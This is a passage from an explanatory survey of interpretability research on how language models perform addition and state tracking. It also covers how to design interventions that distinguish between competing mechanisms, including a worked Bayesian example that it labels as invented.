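They then applied it to language models on the indirect object identification task, creating variants of each model by intervening on components outside its circuit. The average score between GPT-2 and Pythia models was 0.13, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families. Earlier circuit studies had also reported that the families work differently. But more than one explanation could also fit the results of those studies, so only the hand-written programs have a known answer to check the method against.

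How specific the description has to be depends on its purpose. Knowing that a network adds with five circles is enough to predict which frequencies it needs. To predict which sums the network will get wrong when only one circle is left, a researcher also has to know whether it uses the Clock or the Pizza algorithm.

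## Do language models add by an algorithm or by heuristics?

Unlike the small networks that add by rotating angles, which learned only arithmetic, a language model learns to add as a by-product of predicting text. Researchers have reached opposite conclusions about how language models add, sometimes from the same model. Most of the experiments use sums that the model answers in a single forward pass, with the answer as its next token. A model that writes out its working can also store intermediate results in the text, so evidence about one way of adding may not apply to the other. The accuracy figures describe particular models, some released as early as 2021, and do not show what current systems can do.

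### Neurons that act like rules

The best-known evidence for heuristics comes from Nikankin and colleagues, who studied Llama3-8B in detail and repeated their main experiments on Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. Their prompts, such as "226 − 68 =", covered the four basic operations with numbers from 0 to 300. Every number and answer was a single token.

They located the circuit by activation patching, replacing activations with values from other prompts such as "21 + 17 =". A few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the last position, where the MLPs in the second half of the model produce the answer. Six heads were enough for addition, but multiplication needed 20.

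The circuit had a faithfulness of 0.96 with everything outside it fixed at its average value. Faithfulness uses the right answer's logit as a share of the highest logit, so a score of 0.96 doesn't mean that the circuit got 96% of the answers right. If the right answer has a logit of 19 and a wrong one has 20, that share is 0.95, but the model gives the wrong answer.

Within the later MLPs, about 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) were enough for high faithfulness. Nikankin and colleagues recorded how each of these neurons responded to every pair of numbers. Some responded to a range of answers, some to numbers that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 5, and some to answers with a 6 in the tens place. One neuron responded when the two numbers in a subtraction were equal, and it promoted the answer "0".

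They then matched neurons to a list of such rules automatically. If a rule covered k prompts, they took the k prompts on which the neuron responded most strongly and checked whether at least 60% of them followed the rule. For neurons that promote answers directly, they also considered how much the neuron raised the right answer's logit. By this test, 91% of the important neurons matched at least one rule. The test is strict for narrow rules but lenient for broad ones. A neuron that responded at random would match "the first number is even" on about 50% of its top prompts, so a modest preference for even numbers is enough to reach 60%.

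Two ablations tested whether the model depends on these neurons. In one, the team zeroed every neuron that matched a given rule. Accuracy on prompts that followed the rule fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, and accuracy on other prompts fell less. The loss was only partial because other rules still supported the right answer and some neurons missed prompts that their rule should have covered.

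The other ablation removed neurons whose rules applied to a single prompt. This reduced accuracy far more than removing the same number of neurons whose rules did not apply. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 such neurons per layer, all with rules that applied to the prompt, reduced accuracy to nearly zero at every stage of training that the team examined.

In a comparison of 50 failed and 50 successful prompts, the failed ones had more matching neurons on average. The team had suspected instead that the model gets a sum wrong when too few rules apply to it. The failed prompts did have slightly less total support for the right answer's logit, but this is weak evidence for heuristics. If these neurons produce the answer, any method that goes wrong will tend to leave the right answer with less support.

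### Numbers on circles

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B too, along with Llama3.1-8B, and concluded that all three use the clock method. They tested sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. In their account, a model represents a number a by nine quantities. One grows in proportion to a, and the other eight are the sine and cosine of an angle on each of four circles:

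angle = 360° · a / T, where T = 2, 5, 10 or 100

They call this shape a generalised helix, because a line combined with a circle makes a spiral. To add 27 and 64 on the circle with period 10, a network would add 252° and 144° to get 396°, which is the same direction as 36°, the angle for numbers ending in 1. On the circle with period 100, it would add 97.2° and 230.4° to get 327.6°, the angle for 91, without carrying a one from the units to the tens.

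"Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" tests whether GPT-J uses the helix by changing the first number in a sum, replacing the vector at that number's token with a reconstruction of the original, and measuring how much the original answer's logit rises. At the best layer, restoring the whole vector raised the logit by 8.34. A reconstruction from the helix raised it by 7.21, one from the nine directions in which the vectors vary most by 6.13, and one from a polynomial with nine terms by 3.09. The helix did worse than the nine directions when the model had to divide by 5, multiply by 1.5 or solve x − a = 0, so GPT-J probably doesn't represent numbers with the helix alone.

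At the last token, a helix for the answer, a + b, also worked well. In some layers it restored more of the logit than the 27 directions of greatest variation did. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14 of GPT-J, bring the helices for the two numbers to the last token. MLPs 14 to 18 then build the helix for the answer, and MLPs 19 to 27 turn it into logits. Kantamneni and Tegmark also described 4,587 important neurons as sums of waves in a, b and a + b. Replacing these neurons' real inputs with the fitted waves, while holding all other neurons at their averages, preserved about 75% of the performance that the real inputs gave.

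The middle step remains unexplained. Kantamneni and Tegmark suggest that the MLPs use the trigonometric identity behind the clock method, but they could not isolate that calculation. The answer's helix also had a smaller effect in Llama3.1-8B than in the other models, and they acknowledge that rotation may be one of several methods used together. Any method, even a lookup table, would produce a helix for a + b if it wrote its answer in the model's usual format for numbers. The experiments are therefore good evidence for how these models represent numbers but weaker evidence for how they add them.

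The two groups may also have studied partly different abilities. GPT-J answered 23% of the addition prompts correctly in Nikankin and colleagues' tests, but 80.5% in Kantamneni and Tegmark's, which used smaller numbers and added instructions to the prompt.

### An estimate and a last digit

A third account comes from a study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model. Researchers approximated its MLPs with a larger set of more interpretable features, then traced which features influenced which. For 36 + 59, they found two paths. One adds a number near 36 to a number near 60 to get a sum near 92. The other uses the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum ends in 5. Together, these give 95, the number nearest to 92 that ends in 5.

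The feature for "6 + 9" was also active in texts with no explicit sum. In one, the model had to predict the publication year, 1995, in a citation of volume 36 of a journal. The year is the volume number plus 1959, so the last digits of the numbers being added are again 6 and 9. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for "9 + 9", the predicted year changed to 1998, as expected if the feature supplies the last digit.

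The approximation had a reconstruction error of about 22% in Haiku, so it leaves part of the model's computation unexplained. Its predictions about the effects of interventions also became less accurate over successive layers. When asked how it had added the numbers, the model described carrying a one, which matches neither path, so a model's own description is poor evidence about its method.

The features in both paths resemble the rules for ranges and last digits in Llama3-8B, and the researchers describe them as heuristics. But together they can form a general procedure: choose the number with the right last digit nearest to the estimate. This gives the right answer for every sum if the estimate is always less than 5 away from the true sum. Whether the procedure counts as an algorithm depends on how reliable the estimate is, which researchers could measure.

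### Rules as parts of a rotation

A neuron that looks like a heuristic on its own could also be part of a rotation. Suppose three neurons write to a circle with period 5, in the directions 0°, 120° and 240°. Each neuron's activation is the cosine of the angle between its direction and the sum's direction. A sum that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 5 is at 72° on the circle, so the activations are 0.31, 0.67 and −0.98. Adding the three directions, each multiplied by its activation, gives a vector that points to exactly 72°. The same three neurons give the right direction for every other sum.

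A researcher who recorded only the second neuron would find it active for remainders of 1 and 2 and negative for the rest, and might classify it as a rule about remainders. Removing it changes the total from 72° to 47°. The nearest correct position is still 72°, so the network gives the same answer with a smaller margin. Neurons that look like heuristics can therefore together perform an exact rotation, and the network can still give the same answer after losing one of them.

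Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found neurons that work together in this way in layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B. They selected the 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the layer's MLP, that write most strongly to the directions that carry the answer. Setting these neurons to zero cut accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%. When they instead removed all the neurons in that MLP except these 28, accuracy was still 86%.

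The 28 neurons fall into groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and each group writes to a circle with the same period. For 18 + 4, the contributions within a group add up to a vector that points towards the position of 22 on that group's circle. Two of the neurons encode whether the sum is odd or even. Removing only these two shifted probability from the right answer to neighbouring numbers of the wrong parity.

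This coordination is stronger evidence for a general procedure than the helix alone. Unrelated rules could happen to add up to the right direction for some sums, but there is little reason to expect them to form groups that each do this on a separate circle. The evidence is still incomplete, because accuracy fell by 9 points without the other neurons. Most of that loss came from sums of two large numbers, so the selection probably missed neurons with longer periods.

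The step that combines the two numbers is still only partly clear. Each neuron in Llama's MLPs takes two readings of the stream, passes one through a nonlinear function, and multiplies the results. The clock method's identity requires multiplication. In questions about months, weekdays and hours, each reading depended mainly on a different number in about 17 of the 28 neurons. In ordinary addition, however, both readings of every neuron depended on both numbers, so the experiment doesn't isolate the identity there either.

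### Six months after August

Feucht and colleagues found these neurons while studying questions such as "What month is six months after August?" Llama treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and then converts 14 to February. It does this even though it represents months on a circle with twelve positions and could have answered by moving six places around it.

They tested this by copying the part of the stream that carries the answer from one kind of prompt to another. When they copied it from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model answered February about as reliably as it normally answers such questions. When they copied it from the months question into an addition prompt, the model never answered with a month, and it gave the predicted sum in over 60% of cases, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high.

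Alignment search had found the relevant directions separately for each task and had not optimised them for these swaps between tasks, so a shortcut that happened to fit one task is a less likely explanation than usual. In a less convincing test, the team also changed the answers by moving the state to the position of a different sum on each circle, but they enlarged the circles tenfold to do it, which may have pushed the model well outside its natural range.

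The swaps also showed where some errors arise. The model incorrectly answers many questions such as "What month is twenty months after October?" When the team copied the state from these failed questions into addition prompts, the model gave the correct sum (30 in this example) in 63% of interventions. In those cases, the model had added correctly but failed to convert the sum to a month, which the final answer alone would not have shown.

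All six periods divide 100 exactly, so 14 and 114 have the same position on every circle. If the circles carry the sum, the model should sometimes confuse the two numbers, which would explain the answers that were too high by 100. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model never needs to represent the hundreds place in these questions because the sums are small.

### Which observations separate the accounts?

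Most of the ablation results fit all three accounts. If the model adds by rotation, for example, a neuron contributes most to sums near the peak of its wave, so removing the neurons that match a particular sum should do more damage than removing others. The same should be true if the neurons are independent rules.

| Observation | Accounts that predict it |
|---|---|
| Heads copy the numbers to the last position, and later MLPs produce the answer | All three |
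| Neurons respond to last digits or remainders | All three |
| Removing neurons that match a sum does more damage than removing others | All three |
| Accuracy falls gradually as more neurons are removed | All three |
| A neuron responds to a single range of answers | Independent rules; an estimate plus a last digit |
| Neurons with the same period add up to the right angle | Rotation |
| The model confuses a sum with that sum plus 100 | Rotation |

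The fifth row is hard to explain with waves alone. One neuron in Llama3-8B matched the rule "the answer is between 240 and 270". A neuron that followed a single wave with period 100 and peaked at 255 would respond just as strongly to answers near 155 and 355. With numbers from 0 to 300, about 28% of its top prompts would have answers between 240 and 270, but a match requires 60%.

However, this neuron is in the last layer, where the model has to turn its result into a score for each token. A rotation in the middle layers followed by rule-like neurons near the output would explain both sets of results. Testing this would require classifying the neurons that compute the sum separately from those that convert it into token scores. Nikankin and colleagues pooled the important neurons from all the later layers, so their 91% figure combines the two groups.

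### Looking for the carry

The addition method children learn at school uses another intermediate value, the carry. None of the three accounts requires a separate carry, and the swap in *Parasite Features* that seemed to change Llama's carry gave little evidence that the model uses one. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, looked for a carry in Olmo-3-7B at successive stages of post-training.

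Using the model's internal values at the end of the prompt, simple classifiers identified the carry into a column correctly 71% to 74% of the time, compared with 57% for always guessing the more common value. This is weak evidence that the model uses a carry, because the digits determine the carry, so a classifier might recover it from information about the digits alone.

Dalton then tried three ways of changing the carry into one column, using sums in which this should change only one digit of the answer:

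- Moving the state along the direction that the classifiers used had no more effect than moving it in random directions.
- Alignment search on 64 new pairs of sums gave the predicted answer in 1.6% of cases at the earliest stage and 12.5% at the final one, although the swapped region covered about half of the stream's dimensions.
- Copying the activations of the eight tokens just before the relevant column, at layer 27, never gave the complete predicted answer on 64 pairs.

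These results are evidence against a single carry variable controlling the answer at the places where Dalton intervened. The model could still spread the carry over more tokens or layers, or store it in a form these methods cannot isolate. The last two methods acted just before the model worked out a column, so the model may also have recovered the carry from earlier text.

The failures are much weaker evidence against algorithms in general. A model that added by rotation, or by combining an estimate with a last digit, would have no separate carry to swap, so attempts to swap one would also fail.

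### What small numbers leave untested

Adding single-token numbers is easier because the model doesn't have to line up digits from different tokens or pass a carry along many columns, as in 999,999 + 1. Circles with periods up to 100 also can't identify a larger sum on their own, so a method that works perfectly for small numbers may not extend to longer ones. Nikankin and colleagues warn that a model that reads each digit as a separate token might work differently.

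Small sums are also more likely to appear in training data. Dalton searched the public data from Olmo's later training for 98 test sums of each length and found 76 of the two-digit sums, one of the four-digit sums and none of the six-digit ones. Olmo's accuracy across the three stages of training, with and without written working, was about 98% to nearly 100% on two-digit sums but 60% to 73% on six-digit ones.

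If every digit had the same independent chance of error, an accuracy of 98% at two digits would imply about 94% at six. The larger drop is evidence against a procedure that handles every column equally reliably. The drop could come from memorised short sums, or from a real procedure that becomes less reliable when it must track more digits.

In *Beyond the Readout*, Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026) studied Gemma4-12B, a model that writes numbers one digit at a time. They used additions and subtractions with answers from 0 to 99, presented as text or images. For each combination of operation and format, they searched the stream just before the answer for 22 directions along which a swap would change the result.

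Directions found for one operation also worked well for the other, with on average 77.3% of the effect of the other operation's own directions when the format stayed the same. Directions for the same operation recovered only 53.2% of the effect between text and images, but 91.4% after the team rotated and rescaled the changes. The model therefore seems to store answers to addition and subtraction in a similar way. Different neurons could still compute those answers. In Llama3-8B, roughly 45% of the important neurons for each operation were unique to it.

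The team then separated the directions that determine the next digit from 13 others that have almost no direct effect on it. For two answers with the same first digit, such as 52 and 57, swapping the number in these 13 directions left the first digit unchanged, and in 77.6% of cases it changed the second digit to the predicted one. The model had therefore computed information about the second digit before it wrote the first. This makes sense for 17 + 35, because the first digit of 52 depends on the carry from the units.

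These experiments reveal less about how the model adds, because the swaps took place in layer 43 of 48, when the model had nearly finished computing the answer. But they do suggest that the circles found in Llama are not equally important in every model. The 11 directions that best matched the circles recovered 84% of the swap's effect in Llama-3.1-8B but only 23% in Gemma4-12B.

### Sums worked out in writing

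A model that writes out its working can follow the school method on the page and still add each pair of digits internally by rotation or by rules. Written reasoning raised the accuracy of the final version of Olmo-3-7B from 86.9% to 93.1% on 291 sums for which it completed answers both with and without that reasoning. The two earlier versions showed no statistically significant gain.

Dalton tested whether the written carries matter by blocking later tokens from attending to particular statements. Blocking a statement that uses a carry, such as "2 + 4 + 1 (carry)", changed the corresponding digit of the answer hardly more often than blocking a random statement. Blocking both that statement and the preceding one, where the model had worked out the carry, disrupted the final version significantly more than blocking a random pair of statements.

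The model can probably recover the carry from either statement, which would explain why blocking only one has little effect. But blocking both also changed other digits and sometimes stopped the model from finishing its answer, so not all of the damage came from losing the carry.

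## How can a test be built that tells two mechanisms apart?

A test can tell two mechanisms apart only if they would produce different results. Most of the ablations in the addition studies can't do this because all the competing mechanisms would produce the same result. A better approach is to start with those mechanisms, work out what result each would produce under a particular intervention, and only then run it.

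### Four ways to track a shuffle

Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, took this approach to state tracking, which means keeping a record of a situation as it changes. They trained GPT-2 and Pythia models on sequences of 100 permutations of three or five objects. After each permutation, the model had to give the current order of the objects. They considered four algorithms:

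- The sequential algorithm applies one permutation per layer, from left to right.
- The parallel algorithm finishes in a fixed number of layers, however long the sequence is. Such a method exists for three objects, but for five the required depth should grow with the length.
- The associative algorithm combines neighbouring permutations into pairs, then pairs into fours, and so on.
- The parity-associative algorithm first works out whether the total number of two-object swaps is odd or even, which takes a fixed number of layers. This parity rules out half of the possible orders, and the algorithm finds the rest of the answer associatively.

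To tell the two mechanisms apart, the team used pairs of sequences that differed only in the first permutation. They ran the model on one sequence and, at a single layer, replaced its internal states at the first few positions with those from the other. The number of positions they had to replace to make the model give the other sequence's answer shows how far information about the first permutation had travelled by that layer.

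For a sequence of eight permutations, the algorithms predict these numbers:

| Algorithm | After layer 1 | After layer 2 | After layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Parallel, if it finishes in layer 2 | 1 | 8 | 8 |
| Associative | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Parity-associative, if it finds the parity in layer 2 | 2 | 8 for the parity, 4 for the rest | 8 |

A second experiment tests the same predictions. If the model is associative, a simple classifier should be able to read the current order from the internal states at two positions after layer 1, at four positions after layer 2 and at eight positions after layer 3.

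The trained models fell into two groups, one matching the associative pattern and the other the parity-associative pattern. Models could fall into different groups even when their training runs differed only in the order of the data. The classifiers and the patching always gave the same grouping. Li and colleagues found no sign of the sequential or parallel algorithms. Pythia-160M's accuracy had already ruled out the sequential one. With twelve layers, the model could use that algorithm to track only about a dozen permutations, but it was accurate on much longer sequences.

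Patching could separate the two remaining algorithms only when the two sequences in a pair led to final orders with different parities. When the parities match, both algorithms predict the same pattern, and both groups of models produced it. A parity-associative model computes the parity in its early layers, so when the parities differ, replacing the first few positions in later layers leaves it with the wrong parity. With only same-parity pairs, the likelihood ratio between the two algorithms would have been close to 1, however many sequences the team tested.

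The two algorithms also differ in ways that don't depend on patching:

| Measurement | Associative models | Parity-associative models |
|---|---|---|
| Where a linear classifier can read the parity | In the final layer or nowhere | From early layers onwards |
| Sequence length at which accuracy falls below 98% | The same for the parity and the full order | Longer for the parity |
| Share of sequence lengths at which some head clearly favours odd permutations (three objects) | At most 3% | Up to 90% |

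In the parity-associative models trained on three objects, the classifier gave the right order a probability of about one-third at about the second layer. This fits the parity account especially well. Three of the six possible orders have each parity, so a classifier that can detect only the parity should give the right order a probability of one-third.

Li and colleagues caution that these patterns are necessary but not sufficient for each algorithm, and that the real mechanisms are probably more complicated. In the parity-associative models, the part that finds the rest of the answer seemed brittle and may rely on heuristics or memorisation. A test can therefore establish how information moves through a network without showing how the network combines it at each step.

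### Predicting errors from a circuit

A proposed mechanism should also predict the inputs on which the network will fail. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* includes such a test. The researchers trained small models on Python code and forced most of the weights to zero, leaving few enough connections to trace by hand. One circuit determines whether the model ends a list with one closing bracket or, if the list is nested inside another, two.

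The circuit uses two attention heads. The first gives nearly equal weight to every token so far, so its output is the proportion of those tokens that are opening brackets. The second turns this proportion into a yes-or-no signal, because its softmax gives nearly all the weight to the higher of two scores, one for "nested" and one fixed.

Suppose, for illustration, that the circuit closes a list with two brackets when the proportion of opening brackets is above 0.07, and with one otherwise. A flat list with one opening bracket in 20 tokens has a proportion of 0.05, and a nested list with two has 0.10, so the circuit gets both right. If an earlier comment contains an unmatched opening bracket, the flat list also reaches 0.10, and we would expect the model to wrongly close it with two brackets. If the nested list is 40 tokens long, its proportion drops to 0.05, and we would expect the model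 to wrongly close it with one.

The researchers confirmed both kinds of error in the complete model as well as the isolated circuit. On long lists, the errors closely followed the strength of the signal that carries the proportion. Ordinary dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists.

A circuit that counted unmatched brackets exactly would also make the first error unless it recognised comments. The second error is better evidence against exact counting, because the nesting depth doesn't change as a list gets longer. But attention can become diluted in long inputs for other reasons, so the dense models' failure is only weak evidence that they average too.

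A sharper test would combine the two changes. Adding an unmatched bracket before the 40-token nested list makes the proportion 3/41, or 0.073, just above the threshold. An averaging model should get the answer right again, because the two errors cancel. There is no obvious reason why an exact counter that is less accurate on long inputs would recover when a misleading bracket is added.

### Extracting a whole program

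Testing predictions is easier if the proposed mechanism is a program that a researcher can run. RASP is a programming language whose basic operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. Its "select" operation scores pairs of positions as attention does, its "aggregate" operation averages values over positions, and its element-wise operations correspond to MLPs. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for turning a trained transformer into a program of this kind.

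The first step rewrites the network as a program without simplifying it. Each route through the layers becomes a separate variable, so the program grows exponentially with depth. On the task of finding the most frequent character in a string, a one-layer network with four heads becomes 56 lines, and a four-layer network with four heads per layer becomes 16,201,616 lines. The rewriting is exact only if a fixed linear operation can replace each normalisation step.

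The second step removes everything the answers don't depend on. The method replaces parts of the program with zeros or constants and keeps a replacement if the outputs still match the network's. It then tries to swap the remaining matrices for simple rules such as "the key equals the query". In practice, the method prunes in stages and never writes out all 16 million lines. The team counted an extraction as successful if the program's output matched the network's at every scored position on at least 90% of inputs. On the task of finding the most frequent character, the programs for both networks shrank to the same three lines, which count the characters and output the most common one.

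One of the extracted programs shows that averaging doesn't have to fail on long inputs. Its network reads strings of opening and closing brackets nested up to four deep. The program averages over the text to get the proportions of opening brackets, closing brackets and the single marker that starts the text. It allows another opening bracket only if

opening − closing < 4 · start marker

With 51 opening and 49 closing brackets, the left side is 2/101 and the right side is 4/101. Both sides have the same denominator, so the comparison doesn't depend on the length, apart from rounding. The network had trained on strings of up to 50 tokens, and it made no mistakes on 98.3% of strings of 101 to 150 tokens. The circuit for Python lists had no such reference point, so the same kind of average caused errors.

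Whether the method found a program was closely related to whether the network worked on inputs longer than those in training:

| Type of task | Networks that generalised to longer inputs | Networks that did not |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic, such as sorting and copying | Programs for all 8 tasks | None for 3 tasks |
| Recognising formal languages | Programs for 9 of 14 languages | None for 3 languages |

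Huang and colleagues interpret this as evidence that transformers that generalise to longer inputs often run short programs. One of the tasks without a program was deciding whether a string contains an odd number of ones, which a two-state machine can do. The best network for that task scored 94% on the lengths it was trained on and 68% on strings of 51 to 100 bits.

A failed extraction is much weaker evidence than a successful one. In the five languages where networks generalised but the method found no program, it failed because it couldn't replace normalisation with a linear operation. Those networks might still follow short algorithms. Generalisation and extraction also matched less closely when the team trained ten networks per task from different random starting points. For one copying task, all ten generalised but only seven yielded programs. For another task, two yielded programs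 although none of the ten generalised.

Poor generalisation doesn't always mean a tangled mechanism. Six networks were almost perfect on the training lengths but poor on the longest inputs. The team could extract programs from three of them once it required the programs to match only on the training lengths.

Even a successful program needs further testing. The team both pruned and scored the programs on inputs of up to 150 tokens, so a 90% match shows that a program summarises the network well at those lengths. The evidence would be stronger if the program also predicted which unusual inputs the network gets wrong, as the bracket circuit did.

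### Practising on networks with a known answer

Before applying a test to a network whose algorithm is unknown, a researcher can check whether the test gives the right answer on networks whose algorithms are known. Tracr produces such networks by compiling RASP programs.

Compiled networks are very different from trained ones. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) point out in *InterpBench* that most of the weights and activations in compiled networks are zero, that these networks use only a small part of their internal space for the task, and that none of their features are in superposition. A noise test that works on a compiled network has therefore not been tested on overlapping features. Miller and colleagues found that even the "true" circuit can depend on the method of ablation.

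InterpBench is a set of 86 small transformers that are closer to ordinary trained networks. Most learned by gradient descent to imitate a compiled program's internal steps as well as its answers. During training, the team replaced a value inside the program's run on one input with the corresponding value from its run on another, made the same replacement in the matching part of the network, and penalised any difference between the program's output and the network's.

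An earlier version of this training swapped values only in the parts of the network that had a counterpart in the program. The other parts could therefore do some of the computation even if the network passed every swap test. Gupta and colleagues therefore swapped values in the other parts too and penalised any effect on the answer. Their 16 main networks passed both kinds of test on all the validation data.

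On InterpBench, one method of finding circuits clearly outperformed another, although an earlier comparison based on circuits that people had worked out by hand had found little difference between them. The better method removes connections and checks the effect of each removal, while the other uses gradients to learn which components to keep. But the gradients in the benchmark's networks were unusually small, possibly because of their special training, so the benchmark may have put the gradient method at a disadvantage that it wouldn't have in ordinary networks.

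Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the intended circuits may not be entirely correct, since some components outside them affected the output under zero ablation. This may be because training allowed those components to contribute a constant, which zero ablation removes. The networks are also tiny and perform one task each, so they have too few features to show superposition.

A benchmark for telling mechanisms apart needs networks that give the same answers by different methods. Sun and Toneva used the InterpBench training method to make such networks from their six list-checking programs. Their measure distinguished the programs, which a test of whether a network could do the task would not have done, because all the networks were at least 96% accurate.

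Failing on such simple networks is strong evidence against a test, since a language model is likely to be harder. Passing is weaker evidence for it, because a language model may contain backups and hidden pathways that the small networks lack. Liu and Chen partly address this problem by planting pathways with a known mechanism in a real language model.

### Is it only a boost to certain words?

Sometimes a trivial side effect of the intervention could explain a result that seems to show an algorithm. Lippl, McGee and colleagues (2026), in *AlgoTrace*, studied how the language model Phi-4 looks for the shortest route through a set of cities. They grouped similar internal states from the model's written reasoning and made a vector from each group's attention outputs. Adding one vector to the residual stream raised the share of routes that always go to the nearest unvisited city by 56%. Adding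 another more than doubled the number of different routes the model tried.

These effects suggest that each vector triggers a step of an algorithm. But a vector could instead raise the logits of certain words, such as "check" or "compare", which would change the text without triggering any computation. To test this, the team added the same vectors after the last layer, just before the matrix that produces the logits. A vector added there can still boost words, but no later layer can respond to it within the same forward pass. The team tried eleven strengths, from 0.5 to 1,000, and subtracted the largest effect from that of the original intervention.

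A second control replaced each vector with a new one built only from the 100 words that the original vector promotes most.

| Behaviour | Original vector | Original effect minus last-layer effect | Vector rebuilt from its top words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of nearest-city routes | +56% | +33% | +21% |
| Number of different routes | +144% | +74% | +62% |
| Position of the final answer (lower is earlier) | −82% | −64% | −16% |
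| Words about verification | +707% | +516% | +72% |
| Words about comparison | +1,104% | +1,060% | +2,459% |

For the number of routes, a direct boost to words could explain about half the effect. The rest depends on later layers using the vector. The rebuilt vectors were weaker than the originals for the first four behaviours.

The last row shows why both controls are useful. The vector had little effect on comparison words at the last layer, which rules out a direct boost as the main cause. But the vector rebuilt from its top words had more than twice the original's effect, so the original may work by passing information about those words to later layers. The last-layer control doesn't rule out this indirect route.

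Lippl and colleagues also picked the layer and strength that gave the largest effect for each behaviour. At one fixed setting, nearest-city routes increased by only 0.7% and comparison words by 31%. Researchers who select the best of many settings should do so on one set of prompts and measure the effect on another.

### A worked design

The same principles apply to an attention head that might be selecting a single item. The numbers in this example are invented. A language model reads a text that says Anna lives in Paris and contains the clue words "Seine", "Louvre" and "French". When asked where Anna lives, the model answers "Paris", and ablating one head makes it fail. At the last token, that head puts a weight of 0.43 on "Paris", a total of 0.48 on the clue words, and the rest on twelve unrelated words.

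These weights fit two hypotheses. The head might select the city next to Anna's name, in which case the weight on the clue words is leakage that later layers ignore. It might instead blend many hints, with the clue words providing most of the evidence. The first step is to write each hypothesis as a formula for the lead, meaning the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of its closest rival, "Rome":

selection: lead = 9.3 · weight on "Paris"

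blending: lead = 2 · weight on "Paris" + 6.6 · weight on the clue words

The researcher chose these numbers so that both formulas give a lead of 4, as measured in the undisturbed model. The head's scores are 4 for "Paris", 3 for each clue word and 0 for the rest. Applying softmax to rescaled scores gives a full curve for each hypothesis:

| Scores multiplied by | Weight on "Paris" | Weight on the clue words | Lead under selection | Lead under blending |
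|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.23 | 0.41 | 2.1 | 3.2 |
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.48 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.29 | 6.6 | 3.3 |
| 4 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 8.8 | 2.2 |

The lead is positive in every row, so the top answer is "Paris" under both hypotheses, and accuracy alone would not distinguish them. Researchers can distinguish them by measuring the lead, because doubling the scores should raise it under selection and lower it under blending.

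A longer text would be a poor test because both hypotheses predict about the same result. With 1,000 unrelated words instead of twelve, the weights on "Paris" and the clue words shrink by the same factor, and the lead falls to about 0.5 under either hypothesis.

The next step is a control that changes the head's output vector as much as sharpening does, since any change that large might disturb later layers. The researcher measures the length of the change from sharpening on each text, then adds a vector of the same length in the direction of the difference between the head's outputs on two unrelated texts. Suppose doubling the scores raises the lead from 4.0 to 6.1, while the control changes it by only 0.4 on average, sometimes up and sometimes down. Then the rise isn't a general effect of disturbing the head.

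To measure the test's reliability, the researcher runs it on small networks trained to answer the same kind of question, 20 by selection and 20 by blending. Before looking at the language model, the researcher defines a pass as a rise of at least 1 when the scores double. 18 of the selecting networks and 2 of the blending ones pass, so a pass gives a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.1, or 9, in favor of selection.

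The language model may not behave like the small networks, so the ratio needs a discount. Suppose the researcher thinks there is an 80% chance that the calibration carries over, and that otherwise a pass is equally likely under both hypotheses, at 50%. Then

P(pass | selection) = 0.8 · 0.9 + 0.2 · 0.5 = 0.82

P(pass | blending) = 0.8 · 0.1 + 0.2 · 0.5 = 0.18

The likelihood ratio drops to 4.6. A researcher who began at even odds now gives selection a probability of 82%. A failed test would have lowered it from 50% to 18%, so the experiment was worth running either way.

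If the test had failed, the head might still have been selecting. Later layers may be tuned to the head's usual output, in which case sharpening it could lower the lead. A test on ordinary text avoids this problem because it doesn't alter the network's internal values.

For this final test, the researcher writes new texts that still say Anna lives in Paris but replace the clue words with "Tiber", "Colosseum" and "Italian". If the head gives the new words the same scores as the old ones, selection predicts an unchanged lead of 4. Under blending, the clue words now support "Rome", and the lead becomes 2 · 0.43 − 6.6 · 0.48, or about −2.3. Blending predicts a specific error on texts that were not used to fit the formulas.

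Other heads complicate this prediction, because they might restore the right answer or also be affected by the misleading clues. To allow for this, suppose the researcher gives the answer "Paris" a probability of 0.8 under selection and 0.4 under blending, and that the two results are independent under each hypothesis. If the model usually answers "Paris", the likelihood ratio is 0.8/0.4, or 2, and the combined odds in favor of selection are about 9 to 1, a probability of 90%. If it usually answers "Rome", the ratio is 0.2/0.6, and the probability of selection falls from 82% to 60%.

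The measured curve might also match neither hypothesis. If the lead stayed at 4 however the scores were scaled, later components might be compensating for the change, or "Paris" and the clue words might carry equally strong evidence while the unrelated words carried some too. The researcher would then have to write down a third formula and find an intervention for which it predicts a different result from the other two.
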